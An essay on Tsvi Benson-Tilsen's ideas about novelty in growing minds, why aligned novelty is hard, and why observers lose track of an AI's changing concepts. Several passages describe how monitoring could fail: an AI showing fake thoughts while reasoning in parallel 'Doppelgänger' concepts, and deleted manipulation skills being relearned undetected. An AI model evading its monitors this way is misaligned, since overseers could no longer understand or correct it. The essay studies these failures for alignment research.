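# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on novelty in minds and why aligned novelty is hard to secure

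## The problem: wanting an AI that discovers what we do not know

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that affect the world as people intend. In his essays on novelty, most of them from 2022 and 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that people want advanced AI in order to gain understanding that nobody has yet. This makes alignment difficult, because a mind changes as it gains such understanding, and people may lose the ability to tell what it is thinking or what it will do. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023) he writes that a mind which grows beyond human activity "thinks in a language you don't speak". He thinks that understanding things humans don't is also what makes such a mind valuable. It can either teach them or use the knowledge on their behalf, as a plumber does for a customer who has no idea how the pipes work.

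Benson-Tilsen posts online as tsvibt. According to his Foresight Institute profile, he collaborated on "Logical Induction", a paper about reasoning under uncertainty in mathematics, and then joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in June 2017. On his page at Manifund, a funding site, he says he used to work on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can think about anything humans can) and now works on human intelligence enhancement through the Berkeley Genomics Project.

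Benson-Tilsen finished *Gemini modeling* (2022), on how one mind can understand part of another by having a twin of that part, on 17 June 2022. The title is unrelated to Google's Gemini. *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (2022) followed nine days later, and *Does novel understanding imply novel agency / values?* (2022) in October. On 10 January 2023 he completed *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), which sorts new structure by how it relates to the mind that receives it. *The voyage of novelty* followed a week later, and *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* on 11 March. He was still writing on the subject in November 2025, when he said in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) that alignment starts with the question of how to make a highly capable mind whose ultimate effects depend on the judgement of its human operators.

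Benson-Tilsen warns at the start of both January essays that they are "more like research notes than exposition", that his terms may change from one essay to the next, and that he may revise the text. His definitions do change, and some of the changes matter. The October 2022 essay is loose partly on purpose. He admits to some laziness, but he also hopes that very broad statements in rough terms will make the inconsistencies easier to see, and so show what better concepts would have to provide.

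### Mind, element, understanding, novelty

Benson-Tilsen defines "mind" only roughly. He uses the word to cover intelligence, thought, concepts, investigation and truth, and uses "agency" to cover goals, strategy and making things happen in the world. He does not carefully separate the two, and he thinks that mind comes from agency, so something he calls a "mind" in these essays may also pursue goals and act in the world.

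Benson-Tilsen defines an element as "anything that combines to constitute the mind", at any level of description. He lists nearly ninety examples, including skills, memories, axioms, emotions and code. "Structure" is the mass noun for the same stuff, as "furniture" is for chairs and tables. He concedes that the term is so broad that a statement about elements in general may make no sense for a particular one. For example, a mind can create or delete a habit, but it is much less clear that it can create or delete a proposition, if propositions are true or false whether or not anyone thinks of them.

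In Benson-Tilsen's vocabulary, understanding something means possessing structure, and a mind possesses an element when the element is built into it in a way that lets the mind use it. A mind can possess something without being able to explain it, as when a person knows how to walk without knowing how she walks. Storing knowledge is not enough, because the mind must also be able to use it. A human idea of a coffee cup is connected to the abilities to pick one up, talk about it, sort it with other things and learn more about it. A computer running a three-dimensional simulation of a coffee cup holds some kind of knowledge about coffee cups, but without further work the simulation is not connected to any of those abilities.

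Of Benson-Tilsen's terms, novelty changes meaning the most. In June 2022 he defined it as elements that are new to a mind, and creativity as the internal process that makes them. By 10 January 2023 he counted a structure as novel if it had not already been fully explicit in the mind, which includes a method someone has used for years and only now grasps as a method. A week later he described novelty more narrowly, as understanding that does not readily translate into anything the mind already has. A solved sudoku meets the January 10 test but not the narrower one, because the finished grid was not explicit in the solver's mind beforehand, yet every digit translates without loss into terms the solver already had. The January 10 definition is the most useful in general, but the trouble with growing minds comes mainly from novelty that also meets the narrower test, because an observer cannot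 rely on the old vocabulary to understand it.

On any of these definitions, novelty is relative to a mind. Much of what a person learns is new to her but already known to her teacher, and most learning is closer to copying than to creating. A person can also encounter novelty without acquiring it. Someone who watches a car speed past without knowing anything about gas pressure or gears has encountered structure she doesn't possess, and it stays novel to her no matter how many cars she sees. Benson-Tilsen's other example is a superintelligent AI that kills you using something you don't understand.

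### Whether anyone needs such a mind

Benson-Tilsen's argument assumes that people want AGI for the sake of new understanding, and he says outright that this assumption might be false. Humanity might instead get through the period of greatest danger by solving some huge combinatorial problem, which a machine could do by raw search against an explicit criterion, much as a program searches for a good move in Go or a protein of a specified shape. Nobody would then need a mind that invents new ways of thinking. He replies that he doesn't know how to point to such a problem, and that the plans he can point to all seem to need understanding that people lack. He is reporting only what he has found so far, so a good candidate would undermine this reply. It is still reasonable to proceed on the assumption, because stating an explicit criterion for such an important problem would itself probably take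 a good deal of new understanding.

### Where the voyage could safely start

Benson-Tilsen (2023) describes what people want from AGI as a voyage of novelty, a creative search in which a mind keeps taking in ideas and ways of thinking that are new to humans. He diagrams it as a path from the structure an AI starts with to the structure people want it to have.

The path starts wherever the AI happens to be. Benson-Tilsen says it could start safely with "hand-holdable" structure. Structure is hand-holdable if humans can easily enough keep a mind from doing harm with it, both while the mind explores it and while the mind uses it. He gives four overlapping reasons why a piece of structure might qualify.

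Some knowledge gives a mind very little leverage over the world. For example, an AI might know about an obscure species of grass that no human has studied. Nobody could follow its thoughts about the grass in complete detail without learning about the grass too, but this hardly matters unless the grass yields an extremely potent toxin.

Other structure is easy to confine, because people can limit the flow of information between it and the rest of the mind. Benson-Tilsen has little confidence in this method, because the rest of the mind can rebuild the confined structure somewhere else, where the limits don't apply. He calls this second copy a conceptual Doppelgänger.

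His central case is structure that humans understand fully, including everything it contributes to thought and action. If an AI had exactly the human concept of a coffee cup, it would think and act about coffee cups as people do across situations, and a person could predict it by consulting her own concept. He is not sure this can happen in practice. A mind's way of thinking about a thing can always change and expand, and whatever later serves as the AI's coffee-cup concept may have drifted far from the human one.

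Lastly, some structure has a narrow scope by its nature. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is safe in this way. No human understands exactly why it makes a given move, but it only plays games of a narrow kind. Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with science. A scientist keeps rearranging her own thinking to describe an ever wider range of phenomena, so nobody can set the limits of the activity beforehand.

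Of these examples, only the coffee cup is safe because people understand it. The grass is safe because it does so little, and AlphaZero because it only plays board games. An AI built to make important discoveries in many fields won't be safe for either of those reasons. Fences might in principle contain important knowledge, but only if the mind cannot rebuild that knowledge on the other side. As the voyage goes on, safety therefore depends more and more on human understanding.

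Benson-Tilsen also doubts whether hand-holdability belongs to pieces of structure. It may be a property that only whole minds have. If a person could build a nuclear weapon in a garage out of spare junk, each idea involved might be harmless alone but not together, since nobody knows how to enforce a ban on a weapon that is so easy to make. The level of ability matters too. People have a working theory of one another's minds, and at the human level most of it does no great damage. A much more intelligent mind with a much stronger version could manipulate people more deeply and more widely than anyone does now. He adds that at some point scaling up an old ability becomes hard to distinguish from acquiring a new one.

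If this doubt is correct, inspectors could approve each of an AI's concepts individually and still learn little about whether the AI is safe, and any safe starting point would have to be a complete system at a particular level of ability.

The range of ideas that people can make safe may also grow. A human who comes to understand a new idea deeply can follow another mind's version of it, so the idea may become hand-holdable. Benson-Tilsen does not count the case in which engineers design an AI to avoid trampling on the goals of others, because the AI would then be making its own discoveries harmless, and hand-holding is meant to be work that humans do. Hand-holding therefore covers only the part of the voyage that people can follow.

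### Dark matter, and the destination

The diagram also shows what a single person knows. This knowledge lies mostly within the hand-holdable region, with many gaps, and extends slightly beyond it. The mechanical skills for the garage weapon would lie outside the region, as does the ability to bypass people's critical judgement so that they band together against a scapegoat.

Most of the structure that generates this knowledge is hidden from us. For example, something in a person produces walking, and another person can model it by using her own ability to walk, even if neither of them knows what that structure is or how it works. Benson-Tilsen calls such unknown structure dark matter. Some of it consists of ordinary concepts that happen to have no name. Some of it pervades the mind, such as whatever processes humans use to form separate concepts in the first place. He draws much more of the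 pervasive kind, but describes the proportion as an intuitive guess. The same knowledge can also have different dark matter behind it, because there is more than one way to make a mind that has that knowledge. An AI could therefore arrive at familiar human concepts by unfamiliar means, so its having those concepts would be poor evidence about how it works inside.

Parts of the dark matter are probably safe enough. Someone who had never met the modern mathematical idea of a set could still deal fluently with how another mind handles small collections, and both would agree that shuffling pebbles does not change which pebbles there are. But Benson-Tilsen expects hand-holding to be difficult with dark matter in general, because people do not understand it and because it lies closer to the sources of thought, which makes it more powerful. It may also be easy to scale up, as with the theory of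 other minds. He presents this difficulty as a tendency and does not claim to have shown it for every case.

The structure that people would like the AI to eventually acquire probably includes particular results, such as workable designs for nanomachines that humans could understand once they had them. It probably also includes ways of organising thought that produce such designs quickly. The difference matters for safety because engineers can examine a finished design, whereas a new way of thinking alters the mind that uses it and produces further results that nobody has examined.

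To get from the start to the destination, the AI would have to acquire whatever generates human understanding, then concepts new to humanity, then forms of thought new to humanity, and possibly very alien kinds of cognition. The route therefore passes through the dark matter. What the AI finds may fit closely with everything else it knows but remain foreign to human thinking, unless humans follow the voyage.

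Benson-Tilsen calls the voyage fraught because people do not know how to interface with novelty or what determines a mind's effects. The first gap raises the question of whether an observer can keep understanding a mind while its concepts, and the sources of those concepts, keep changing. The second becomes pressing if the voyage requires the AI to act with a good deal of autonomy. He argues in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* that people would then have to know the mind's ultimate ends before it sets out, and know that those ends will stay stable while it meets a wide range of new things without correction. It is unclear whether anyone can fix a mind's values in advance, since the voyage may change the concepts needed to state them.

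## Four ways new structure can relate to a mind

Learning a new word and learning to think in probabilities both add structure to a mind, but the word leaves the rest of the mind much as it was, while thinking in probabilities may change how a person handles almost any question. In his essay of 10 January 2023, Benson-Tilsen names four kinds of novelty to capture such differences. He calls the network of relations among a mind's elements its "system" and puts one of four Greek prefixes before the word: *endo-* (within the system), *dia-* (throughout it), *para-* (alongside it) and *ecto-* (outside it).

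He explains these terms mainly through examples. Two of them, a language and a computer program, cover all four kinds.

### The definitions

Endosystemic novelty connects to the mind's existing elements in much the way they connect to one another. It stays within the mind's present concepts and style of thinking. A new word in a language is endosystemic. When English speakers began to say "podcast", they gave it a plural and put it into sentences as they did with older nouns. A new function in a program is also endosystemic, because the programmer writes it like her other functions and they can call it as they call one another.

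Diasystemic novelty consists of many shifts in the existing elements, or in the relations between them, which add up to something coherent or follow a characteristic pattern. Each shift may be slight, and the shifts may affect only a few elements if those elements shape much of what the mind does. Benson-Tilsen's example from language is a grammatical innovation, which changes how speakers build sentences out of words they already had. His example from programming is refactoring, reorganising code without changing what it does. A programmer might rewrite a program made of objects, each bundling data with the procedures that act on it, as functions that turn inputs into outputs. Benson-Tilsen counts this as diasystemic when the rewriting reveals underlying structure.

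Parasystemic novelty is tightly connected within a subsystem but only loosely connected to the mind as a whole. Scientific jargon and dialects that form within a language are like this. Chemists explain many of their terms using other chemical terms, and most conversations use none of them. In a program, the equivalent is a library, a ready-made body of code that the programmer uses in her own work and sometimes modifies.

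Ectosystemic novelty exists alongside the mind but is barely integrated with it. A narrow interface may connect the two, or some outside mechanism may combine their results. It is less integrated than parasystemic novelty, and it neither starts a tightly connected subsystem nor enlarges one. For a language, an example is an encounter with a foreign language. For a program, Benson-Tilsen's examples are communicating with a separate system through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that the other system accepts, and running the code through a profiler, a tool that measures how the program spends its time.

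He also illustrates the four kinds with the history of a species. A new genetic variant is endosystemic, and the change from asexual to sexual reproduction is diasystemic. The formation of a new species is parasystemic, and an encounter with a virus, which brings alien DNA, is ectosystemic.

Benson-Tilsen thinks of the four terms as overlapping regions in a space of possibilities, not as categories, and contact between languages shows why. When one community comes to dominate another, the dominated community's language may take in a few words at a time from the dominant one, which is endosystemic novelty. The dominant language may instead alter the other throughout, which is diasystemic novelty, or replace it without integrating with it, which he calls destructive ectosystemic novelty. There are no sharp boundaries between these outcomes, and which term applies also depends on which language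 one takes as the starting point. In 2025 he added the term "transsystemic" for elements, such as curiosity, that point beyond the mind.

A change can also spread through a whole system without being novelty. Benson-Tilsen first offers sound shifts, in which speakers come to pronounce many words differently, as an example of diasystemic novelty, but concedes that they barely count because they add almost no new structure. His better example is algebraic notation. Mathematicians once stated equations in words, saying for instance that the desired quantity, squared and taken away from one, leaves nothing. In symbols, this is $1 - x^2 = 0$. The notation is shorter, and it lets a mathematician rearrange an equation by rules that work whatever the equation is about, so it changes how she approaches many problems.

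### The vector analogy and the choice of axes

Benson-Tilsen compares endosystemic novelty to movement along a basis vector, one of the axes of a space. Diasystemic novelty is like movement along a vector that has a positive dot product with many basis vectors, which means it points partly in the direction of each.

Suppose a mind has only four elements, each represented by an axis. The vector $u = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ has a dot product of 1 with the first axis and 0 with the other three, so moving along $u$ changes only the first element. The vector $v = (½, ½, ½, ½)$ has a dot product of ½ with every axis. Both vectors have length 1, since $4 × (½)^2 = 1$. Moving by $v$ therefore changes the mind as much overall as moving by $u$, but it changes each element by only ½. If a movement of the same length were spread evenly across a hundred elements, each would shift by only a tenth, and an observer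 who inspected them separately might dismiss every shift as trivial.

Benson-Tilsen does not discuss a difficulty that these numbers bring out. One can describe the same space with four other axes, also of length 1 and at right angles to one another:

- $a = (½, ½, ½, ½)$
- $b = (½, ½, -½, -½)$
- $c = (½, -½, ½, -½)$
- $d = (½, -½, -½, ½)$

On these axes, $v$ has coordinates $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ because it equals $a$. The vector $u$ now has coordinates $(½, ½, ½, ½)$ because its dot product with each new axis is ½. The two vectors have swapped descriptions, although neither has moved. If the analogy is right, whether a piece of novelty is endosystemic or diasystemic depends on how one divides the mind into elements.

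His example of grammar shows that this is more than a mathematical trick. A language can be described by listing its sentences or by listing its rules. A grammatical innovation slightly changes a huge number of the sentences but adds only one rule, which fits in with the other rules much as a new word fits in with other words. Benson-Tilsen's definition of an element is broad enough to permit both descriptions.

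The best reply is probably that some divisions belong to the mind itself. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes the movements a person uses to unlock her front door as fairly modular. If she kept her keys in a slightly different place, she could change how she reaches for them without relearning the rest. This suggests that an observer has good reason to give a part of a mind its own axis if the mind can change that part while the others go on working as before. Many functions in a well-organised program meet this standard, because a programmer can replace them individually. It is much less clear that the dark matter behind human thought divides this way, because much of it may pervade the mind.

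The analogy also cannot represent parasystemic or ectosystemic novelty, because these differ from the other kinds in how strongly elements connect to one another, and a list of coordinates contains no information about connections.

### Hard cases

Benson-Tilsen doubts that quantum mechanics is diasystemic, at least for most people, and thinks "parasystemic" may be the better description. Someone who studies physics ends up with an intuitive physics of everyday objects, Newtonian mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics. The ideas within each are tightly connected, with looser connections to the others, and each keeps its own uses. For example, she still catches a ball by intuition after learning to calculate with wave functions. People treat quantum mechanics as diasystemic when they use the shift from Newtonian to quantum mechanics to illustrate an ontological crisis, in which an agent's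 new picture of the world lacks the concepts that its goals depend on.

His doubt seems right for the typical student, but it would not apply to a physicist who came to reason about tables and people as patterns in a quantum state. Whether a theory is parasystemic or diasystemic therefore depends on the mind that holds it. This makes the history of physics weak evidence about whether an AI's goals would survive its own discoveries, because the AI might integrate a new theory much more thoroughly than most people do.

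Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis, favours short ones, and shifts probability towards those that have predicted well. Benson-Tilsen describes it as "made of ectosystemic novelty". If one views it as a search for better predictors, each new predictor connects to the others only through the comparison that decides how much probability it gets. He says much the same of markets, including Garrabrant induction (the method from the "Logical Induction" paper), though he sees slightly more integration in them. His description of Solomonoff induction depends on viewing it as a search, because in the mathematical definition every program has some probability from the start and learning only changes the amounts. It is therefore debatable whether the system ever acquires anything new.

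Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services proposes getting general intelligence from many separate components, each of which handles its own kind of task. Benson-Tilsen calls this a mind made entirely of parasystemic novelty. The components cooperate when a job needs several services, but they are less tightly integrated than an agent that makes its decisions centrally and can make anything it understands available to all of its parts. In a comment under the essay, Benson-Tilsen explains that when two systems are each well integrated but only loosely connected, each is parasystemic relative to the other. The word seems to imply a main system that the novelty stands alongside only because he usually has in mind a large mind that has been growing and then gains a little new material.

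Benson-Tilsen does not count a bigger neural network as novelty if engineers could easily change the size of the design, leaving aside any inventions needed to build the hardware. The larger network may still gain more novelty in training. Extra memory is plausibly not novelty either, but it could change the way many of a mind's elements interact. Engineers could therefore cause a diasystemic change without adding a new idea, so a list of a system's new ideas would not include everything that might change its character.

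He also applies the scheme to what humanity already knows. People have written down a great many theories and methods. An agent that could gather and integrate them all might become extremely powerful, for example by learning to manufacture things with atomic precision. He suggests that diasystemic novelty may be the missing ingredient, and guesses that AI systems are more likely to get it by creating their own endosystemic novelty than by reading about it. If so, a large diasystemic change could result from many small additions that each looked ordinary.

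### Pidgins, creoles and two languages at once

A pidgin is a makeshift means of communication between people who share no language. A creole is a full language that can develop when children grow up with a pidgin. Benson-Tilsen takes the instability of pidgins as a sign that the languages they draw on remain ectosystemic to each other. He calls a creole "systemopoetic", or system-making. Like parasystemic novelty, a creole forms a new system, but it has no broader system to join.

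A commenter on the essay proposed a slightly different account, in which two communities that can't understand each other develop a pidgin as an interface, and the pidgin is itself parasystemic novelty. The pidgin starts with little structure, but children add more until it becomes a language independent of its parent languages.

Benson-Tilsen replied that a pidgin contains hardly any stable novelty. A speaker may invent a phrase to convey something subtle, but it mostly disappears afterwards. He pictures "a froth of little connections forming and breaking", and suggests that the lasting part is the speakers' ability to invent such phrases on the spot. He thinks this activity makes the two established languages parasystemic to each other, when they would otherwise be ectosystemic. He warns that he knows very little about pidgins and is relying on the linguist Derek Bickerton, whose descriptions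 are controversial.

Even if Bickerton is wrong about actual pidgins, the exchange helps clarify the scheme by showing that two systems can become better integrated through continual activity between them, without either gaining much permanent structure. Comparing only what each system had stored would not reveal this integration.

Benson-Tilsen ends the essay by asking, without answering, whether diasystemic novelty necessarily brings global changes or whether one can "think in two languages at the same time". His discussion of quantum mechanics doesn't settle this. A physicist can keep several theories in use, but he classes those theories as parasystemic because each forms its own subsystem. Similarly, a programmer who keeps the old version of a program she has refactored has two programs. It is harder to say whether the same elements of a mind could take part in both its old and new ways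 of thinking. If they could, a mind could change throughout and still think in its old terms when asked.

### Neighbouring distinctions

Benson-Tilsen says that whether novelty is endosystemic or diasystemic is a separate question from whether it is explicit or inexplicit. Structure is inexplicit if it works in a mind but isn't available for the mind's other elements to relate to. Some people first meet Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them in the light of evidence, as an explicit idea. They then deliberately apply it across their thinking, so it is both explicit and diasystemic. The routine for unlocking a front door is endosystemic because it fits in with a person's other skills, but she has probably never put it into words. Benson-Tilsen thinks diasystemic novelty tends to be inexplicit, perhaps because it is bigger and because people are immersed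 in it.

When he raises his question about two languages, Benson-Tilsen says that there may be a relation to the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, but doesn't elaborate. Piaget described how children assimilate new experiences to the mental schemes they already have, and accommodate those schemes when the experiences don't fit. Assimilation only loosely resembles the endosystemic case, and accommodation the diasystemic one. Piaget was describing how a child responds to experience, while Benson-Tilsen is describing where the resulting structure ends up. A baby who grasps a new rattle just as she grasps her other toys has assimilated it, but may have gained no new structure. If she then adjusts her grip for a large ball, she has accommodated, but the change affects only that skill.

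Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity means combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity means finding new possibilities within an established way of thinking, and transformational creativity means changing the way of thinking so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Boden also separated ideas that are new to one person from ideas that are new in history. Benson-Tilsen similarly treats novelty as relative to a mind.

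Transformational creativity resembles diasystemic novelty, but an idea can be one without being the other. A mathematician who gives up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines transforms geometry, yet the new geometry may remain a self-contained subject in her mind, which would make it parasystemic. Treating beliefs like betting odds merely combines two familiar things, but it can reorganise how a person thinks about evidence in general. Boden classifies creativity by how someone reaches an idea and what the idea makes possible, not by how far it spreads through that person's mind.

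### Concepts in the AI mathematics of 2026

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated the AI researcher Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He distinguished having an idea "originarily", as its origin, from copying it. He argued that children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word to it, while language models don't. He also said models did poorly on truly novel tasks. Demski agreed, but thought they were slightly creative and would probably improve.

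In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The claim about novel tasks is therefore out of date, but it is less clear that the models originated new concepts.

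In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Alpöge traces the proof to an older argument by Stepanov, but says it grew out of combining two ideas, one of them "new and shocking". He doesn't make clear who first had that idea, though he credits Claude with important later steps. One of the two Poincaré disproofs uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison and two colleagues had defined earlier, as Morrison explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). So far, the proofs look largely combinational in Boden's sense.

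## Why an observer loses track of a growing mind

Mathematicians can study an AI's proof when it combines ideas they already have, but Benson-Tilsen worries about a mind whose ideas become less and less like those of the people watching it. The first half of *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* gives four reasons why an observer would lose track of such a mind. Its parts change while it runs, its new parts are alien to humans, much of its structure is inexplicit, and knowing how a part works now may reveal little about what it will do later.

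### Neurath's ship

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. Benson-Tilsen applies the image to a mind that replaces its parts while it is running. An observer may have a correct model of this mind that later stops being correct.

Suppose a child knows only the positive whole numbers. An observer can safely predict that when the child multiplies two numbers, the answer won't be smaller than either of them. Then the child learns fractions and finds that half of a half is a quarter. The observer's rule no longer holds, and to replace it she has to understand fractions herself. Number is a good candidate for what Benson-Tilsen calls an essentially provisional element, one that will always need to change as the mind grows further. He thinks observers may have to grow in parallel with a mind just to keep understanding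 such elements.

Diasystemic novelty adds to the problem because it shifts many elements of a mind at once. Self-modification adds to it too, because a capable mind that examines its own workings will probably change any property it doesn't endorse on reflection. An observer who doesn't know which properties would survive this scrutiny can't be confident that a particular one will last.

### Alienness

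People often understand one another by using what they have in common. In *Gemini modeling*, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of Alice, who usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she comes downstairs and doesn't get out a bowl. Then she notices green bananas on the counter, gets a bowl, spoon and milk, and takes a box of Cheerios from the cupboard. An observer can work out that Alice thought the Cheerios had run out, inferred from the bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded there were Cheerios after all.

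To explain this, the observer uses the proposition "There are Cheerios in the cupboard", which is roughly the same thing in her mind as in Alice's. Benson-Tilsen calls this gemini modeling, because the observer understands part of Alice's mind by having a twin of that part. By contrast, when she predicts where a tree will fall, she represents the tree's weight and shape, but nothing in her mind does what the weight does in the tree. She has to examine the tree to learn more about it, whereas she can learn more about Alice's belief by thinking about what follows from it and what would refute it.

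A twin is useful only if it is in a similar context. A human gene can do much of its normal work in a mouse embryo, which supplies cells and other genes for it to interact with, but not in a machine that merely copies DNA. Similarly, a proposition needs a mind that draws conclusions and cares whether they are true.

An observer can lose her understanding of an element of a mind even when that element has not changed. Benson-Tilsen compares such an element to computer code that calls a function. Suppose a program adds up a customer's bill by calling another function for the price of each item, and a programmer changes that function to include tax. The code that adds up the bill is unchanged, but it now gives a different total. Similarly, an agent might keep a goal but adopt a new theory of how to make decisions, and then pursue the goal very differently. An observer who shared the goal but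 still had the old decision theory would make the wrong predictions.

Benson-Tilsen argues that alienness compounds, because a new element may be alien in itself and also changes the context for older elements that humans used to understand. A mind that grows a great deal also has to change quickly, and no human mind provides a context that changes as fast.

He compares this to listening to set theorists discuss "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". An outsider can tell that they are reasoning about objects and their properties, but not whether the reasoning is valid, because it may depend on unstated premises. She also can't work out its most important implications.

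### Why an honest translation can fail

Even if an AI explains itself honestly, an observer may lack the concepts needed to understand the explanation. Benson-Tilsen (2023) illustrates this difficulty with a fictional dialogue in *A hermeneutic net for agency*. One character asks how to explain a grandmaster game to a beginner when one player is "weakening the pawn chain". A pawn chain is a line of pawns in which each defends the next. The beginner knows about attacking a queen and blocking a bishop, but no combination of those ideas straightforwardly translates the phrase.

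The explainer could spell out that the bishop attacks the pawn on f2, which defends the pawn on e3, which defends the pawn on d4, so if the first pawn falls, the others become vulnerable. Each statement is true and uses only ideas the beginner knows. But a beginner who follows them far enough to see what matters in the position is learning the concept of a pawn chain. An honest report about novel ideas may therefore have to teach those ideas, and people would have to learn them before they could judge the plan.

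The example shows that translation can take a lot of effort, but not that it is impossible, since beginners do learn about pawn chains. The remedy fails if the AI has too many new concepts for people to learn in time, or if learning each one requires knowing many others.

### Inexplicitness

A mind's own elements generally can't relate to new structure at first, or to the processes that generate it. Benson-Tilsen expects that an observer will usually find such structure hard to relate to as well, much as a teacher can only explain ideas that are available to her.

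An observer can know how people made a mind and still lose track of it, because Benson-Tilsen says that knowing how to grow something "doesn't mean you know how it works". For example, someone could know a great deal about natural selection, which produced human brains, without knowing how a person thinks about chess.

An observer can often manage for a while with a rough understanding of a mind. A customer may know that her plumber can replace a shutoff valve but can't soundproof a room, without knowing how he does the first or why he can't do the second. If the plumber then learns some acoustics, he may combine it with his knowledge of pipes in ways she can't foresee, even though she was right about what he could do before.

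*The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) defines a Doppelgänger of a concept as another concept that does some of the same work in the mind but is psychically distinct from it. Before astronomers realised that the morning star and the evening star were the same object, their ideas of the two were Doppelgängers. Benson-Tilsen also imagines a person with a brain injury who says she is blind, yet reaches straight for the handle of a coffee cup. She can talk about coffee cups in general, while a separate understanding guides her hand.

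An observer may find one concept in a mind and mistakenly assume that it covers everything the mind understands about a subject. An AI could plan how to move a coffee cup by treating it as an object of a certain shape and density, without using its concept of a coffee cup. If engineers monitored only that concept, they would miss the plan.

They could search for other structure that carries much of the same information. Benson-Tilsen thinks this search might catch a mind that displays fake thoughts while doing its real thinking in a parallel set of concepts, because the two sets would match closely. The search would work less well on a Doppelgänger that is partial, spread through many other skills, or rebuilt only when the mind needs it.

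Deleting knowledge, like confining it, can lead to Doppelgängers. If engineers delete an AI's understanding of how to manipulate people but keep training it on tasks where that understanding helps, the AI may relearn it in a form that their tools don't detect.

### Noncomprehensiveness

Benson-Tilsen uses "comprehend" to mean knowing an element well enough to draw some conclusions about it that will hold across a very wide range of future contexts. An observer might describe everything an element does today and still not comprehend it. Benson-Tilsen's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Several separate bodies of mathematical work turned out to share a structure, and unifying them produced a rich new theory. Someone who understood each body of work separately could not easily have inferred the later theory from them.

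Elements of a mind that draw on many others are especially hard to understand. For example, almost anything in a mind could affect what it does on a particular occasion next year, so predicting that action in detail requires some understanding of the whole mind.

The difficulty compounds when parts that an observer understands poorly build new parts. If she understood the builder well, she might know something that all its products must have in common. Otherwise she has no such guarantee about the new parts, which may then build others. Suppose she can understand a part only if she understands what built it, and even then succeeds nine times out of ten. After ten generations, she would understand about 35% of the newest parts, since $0.9^{10} ≈ 0.35$.

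The calculation also assumes that all of an observer's earlier failures to understand a mind carry over to its new parts. Some don't if she can study each new part directly. Benson-Tilsen allows for this when he says that novelty from a poorly understood source is noncomprehended "by default". His argument is strongest when a mind changes itself faster than people can investigate the results.

### Cases where prediction survives

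Most of Benson-Tilsen's premises are claims about what "tends to" happen, so they can't establish that every growing mind will become unpredictable. He describes several exceptions himself.

A simple program can play perfect chess by searching a vast number of positions. Nobody could follow the whole search, but people can see that the program will win any winning position and have no other effects unless its opponent tries to cause them. People can be less certain about Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, whose view of a position can change as new ideas occur to him. A weaker player can't predict his moves, though she can still guess that he will beat her.

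Other exceptions concern the form of a mind's beliefs. An observer may not know whether a mind believes a proposition P, but if the mind thinks in terms of P at all, she can still be confident that its probabilities for P and not-P add up to about 1. This rules out any behaviour that would require the mind to be 90% sure of both. Benson-Tilsen warns that such regularities depend on many elements, so a change in the mind could remove them.

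People can also ignore how a mind found an answer if they can check it and only one answer is possible. Machine-checked proofs, including some from the AI mathematics of 2026, largely fit this exception. A mathematician who understands a theorem's statement and trusts the checking program can accept the theorem without following the AI's thinking. The theorem may have many proofs, but they all establish the same fact. In engineering, many different designs for a machine would often pass the same tests, so parts of the mind that nobody understands determine which design people receive.

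### Whether minds converge on the same concepts

The most serious objection is that capable minds may end up with many of the same concepts because they live in the same world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Far from a physical system, most of its details don't matter, and a much smaller summary captures what does. Wentworth expects a wide range of minds to discover that summary. If he is right, an observer would already have counterparts to many of an AI's concepts, or could acquire them by studying the same things.

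Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have made part of this precise with what they call natural latents. Suppose two minds see two long series of flips of the same biased coin and agree on the probability of every possible result. The first mind has a concept A that accounts for everything the two series have in common, so anyone who knows A learns nothing about one series from the other. The second mind has a concept B that it can work out from either series alone. Then A contains all the information in B, because the two series would share any extra information in B, and A would not account for it. If both concepts meet both conditions, they contain the same information. The coin's bias nearly meets both conditions, because a long series reveals it almost exactly.

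This constrains how alien a concept can be, but only if the two minds make the same predictions. An AI that has discovered something new will predict some things differently from humans, or predict things that humans have never measured. The theorem also doesn't imply that the two concepts play the same role. Two minds could have the same information about a coin and use it differently, just as the goal's effects changed with the agent's decision theory.

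In *Gemini modeling*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that convergence helps. He says that convergent things are more likely to be the same across similar contexts, and he expects propositions to have this advantage because they are connected to truth. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a growing mind, including the processes that produce its concepts, will converge.

Evidence from chess is mixed. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85%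 accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this drop as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers may also discard some familiar information once the network has used it to choose a move.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

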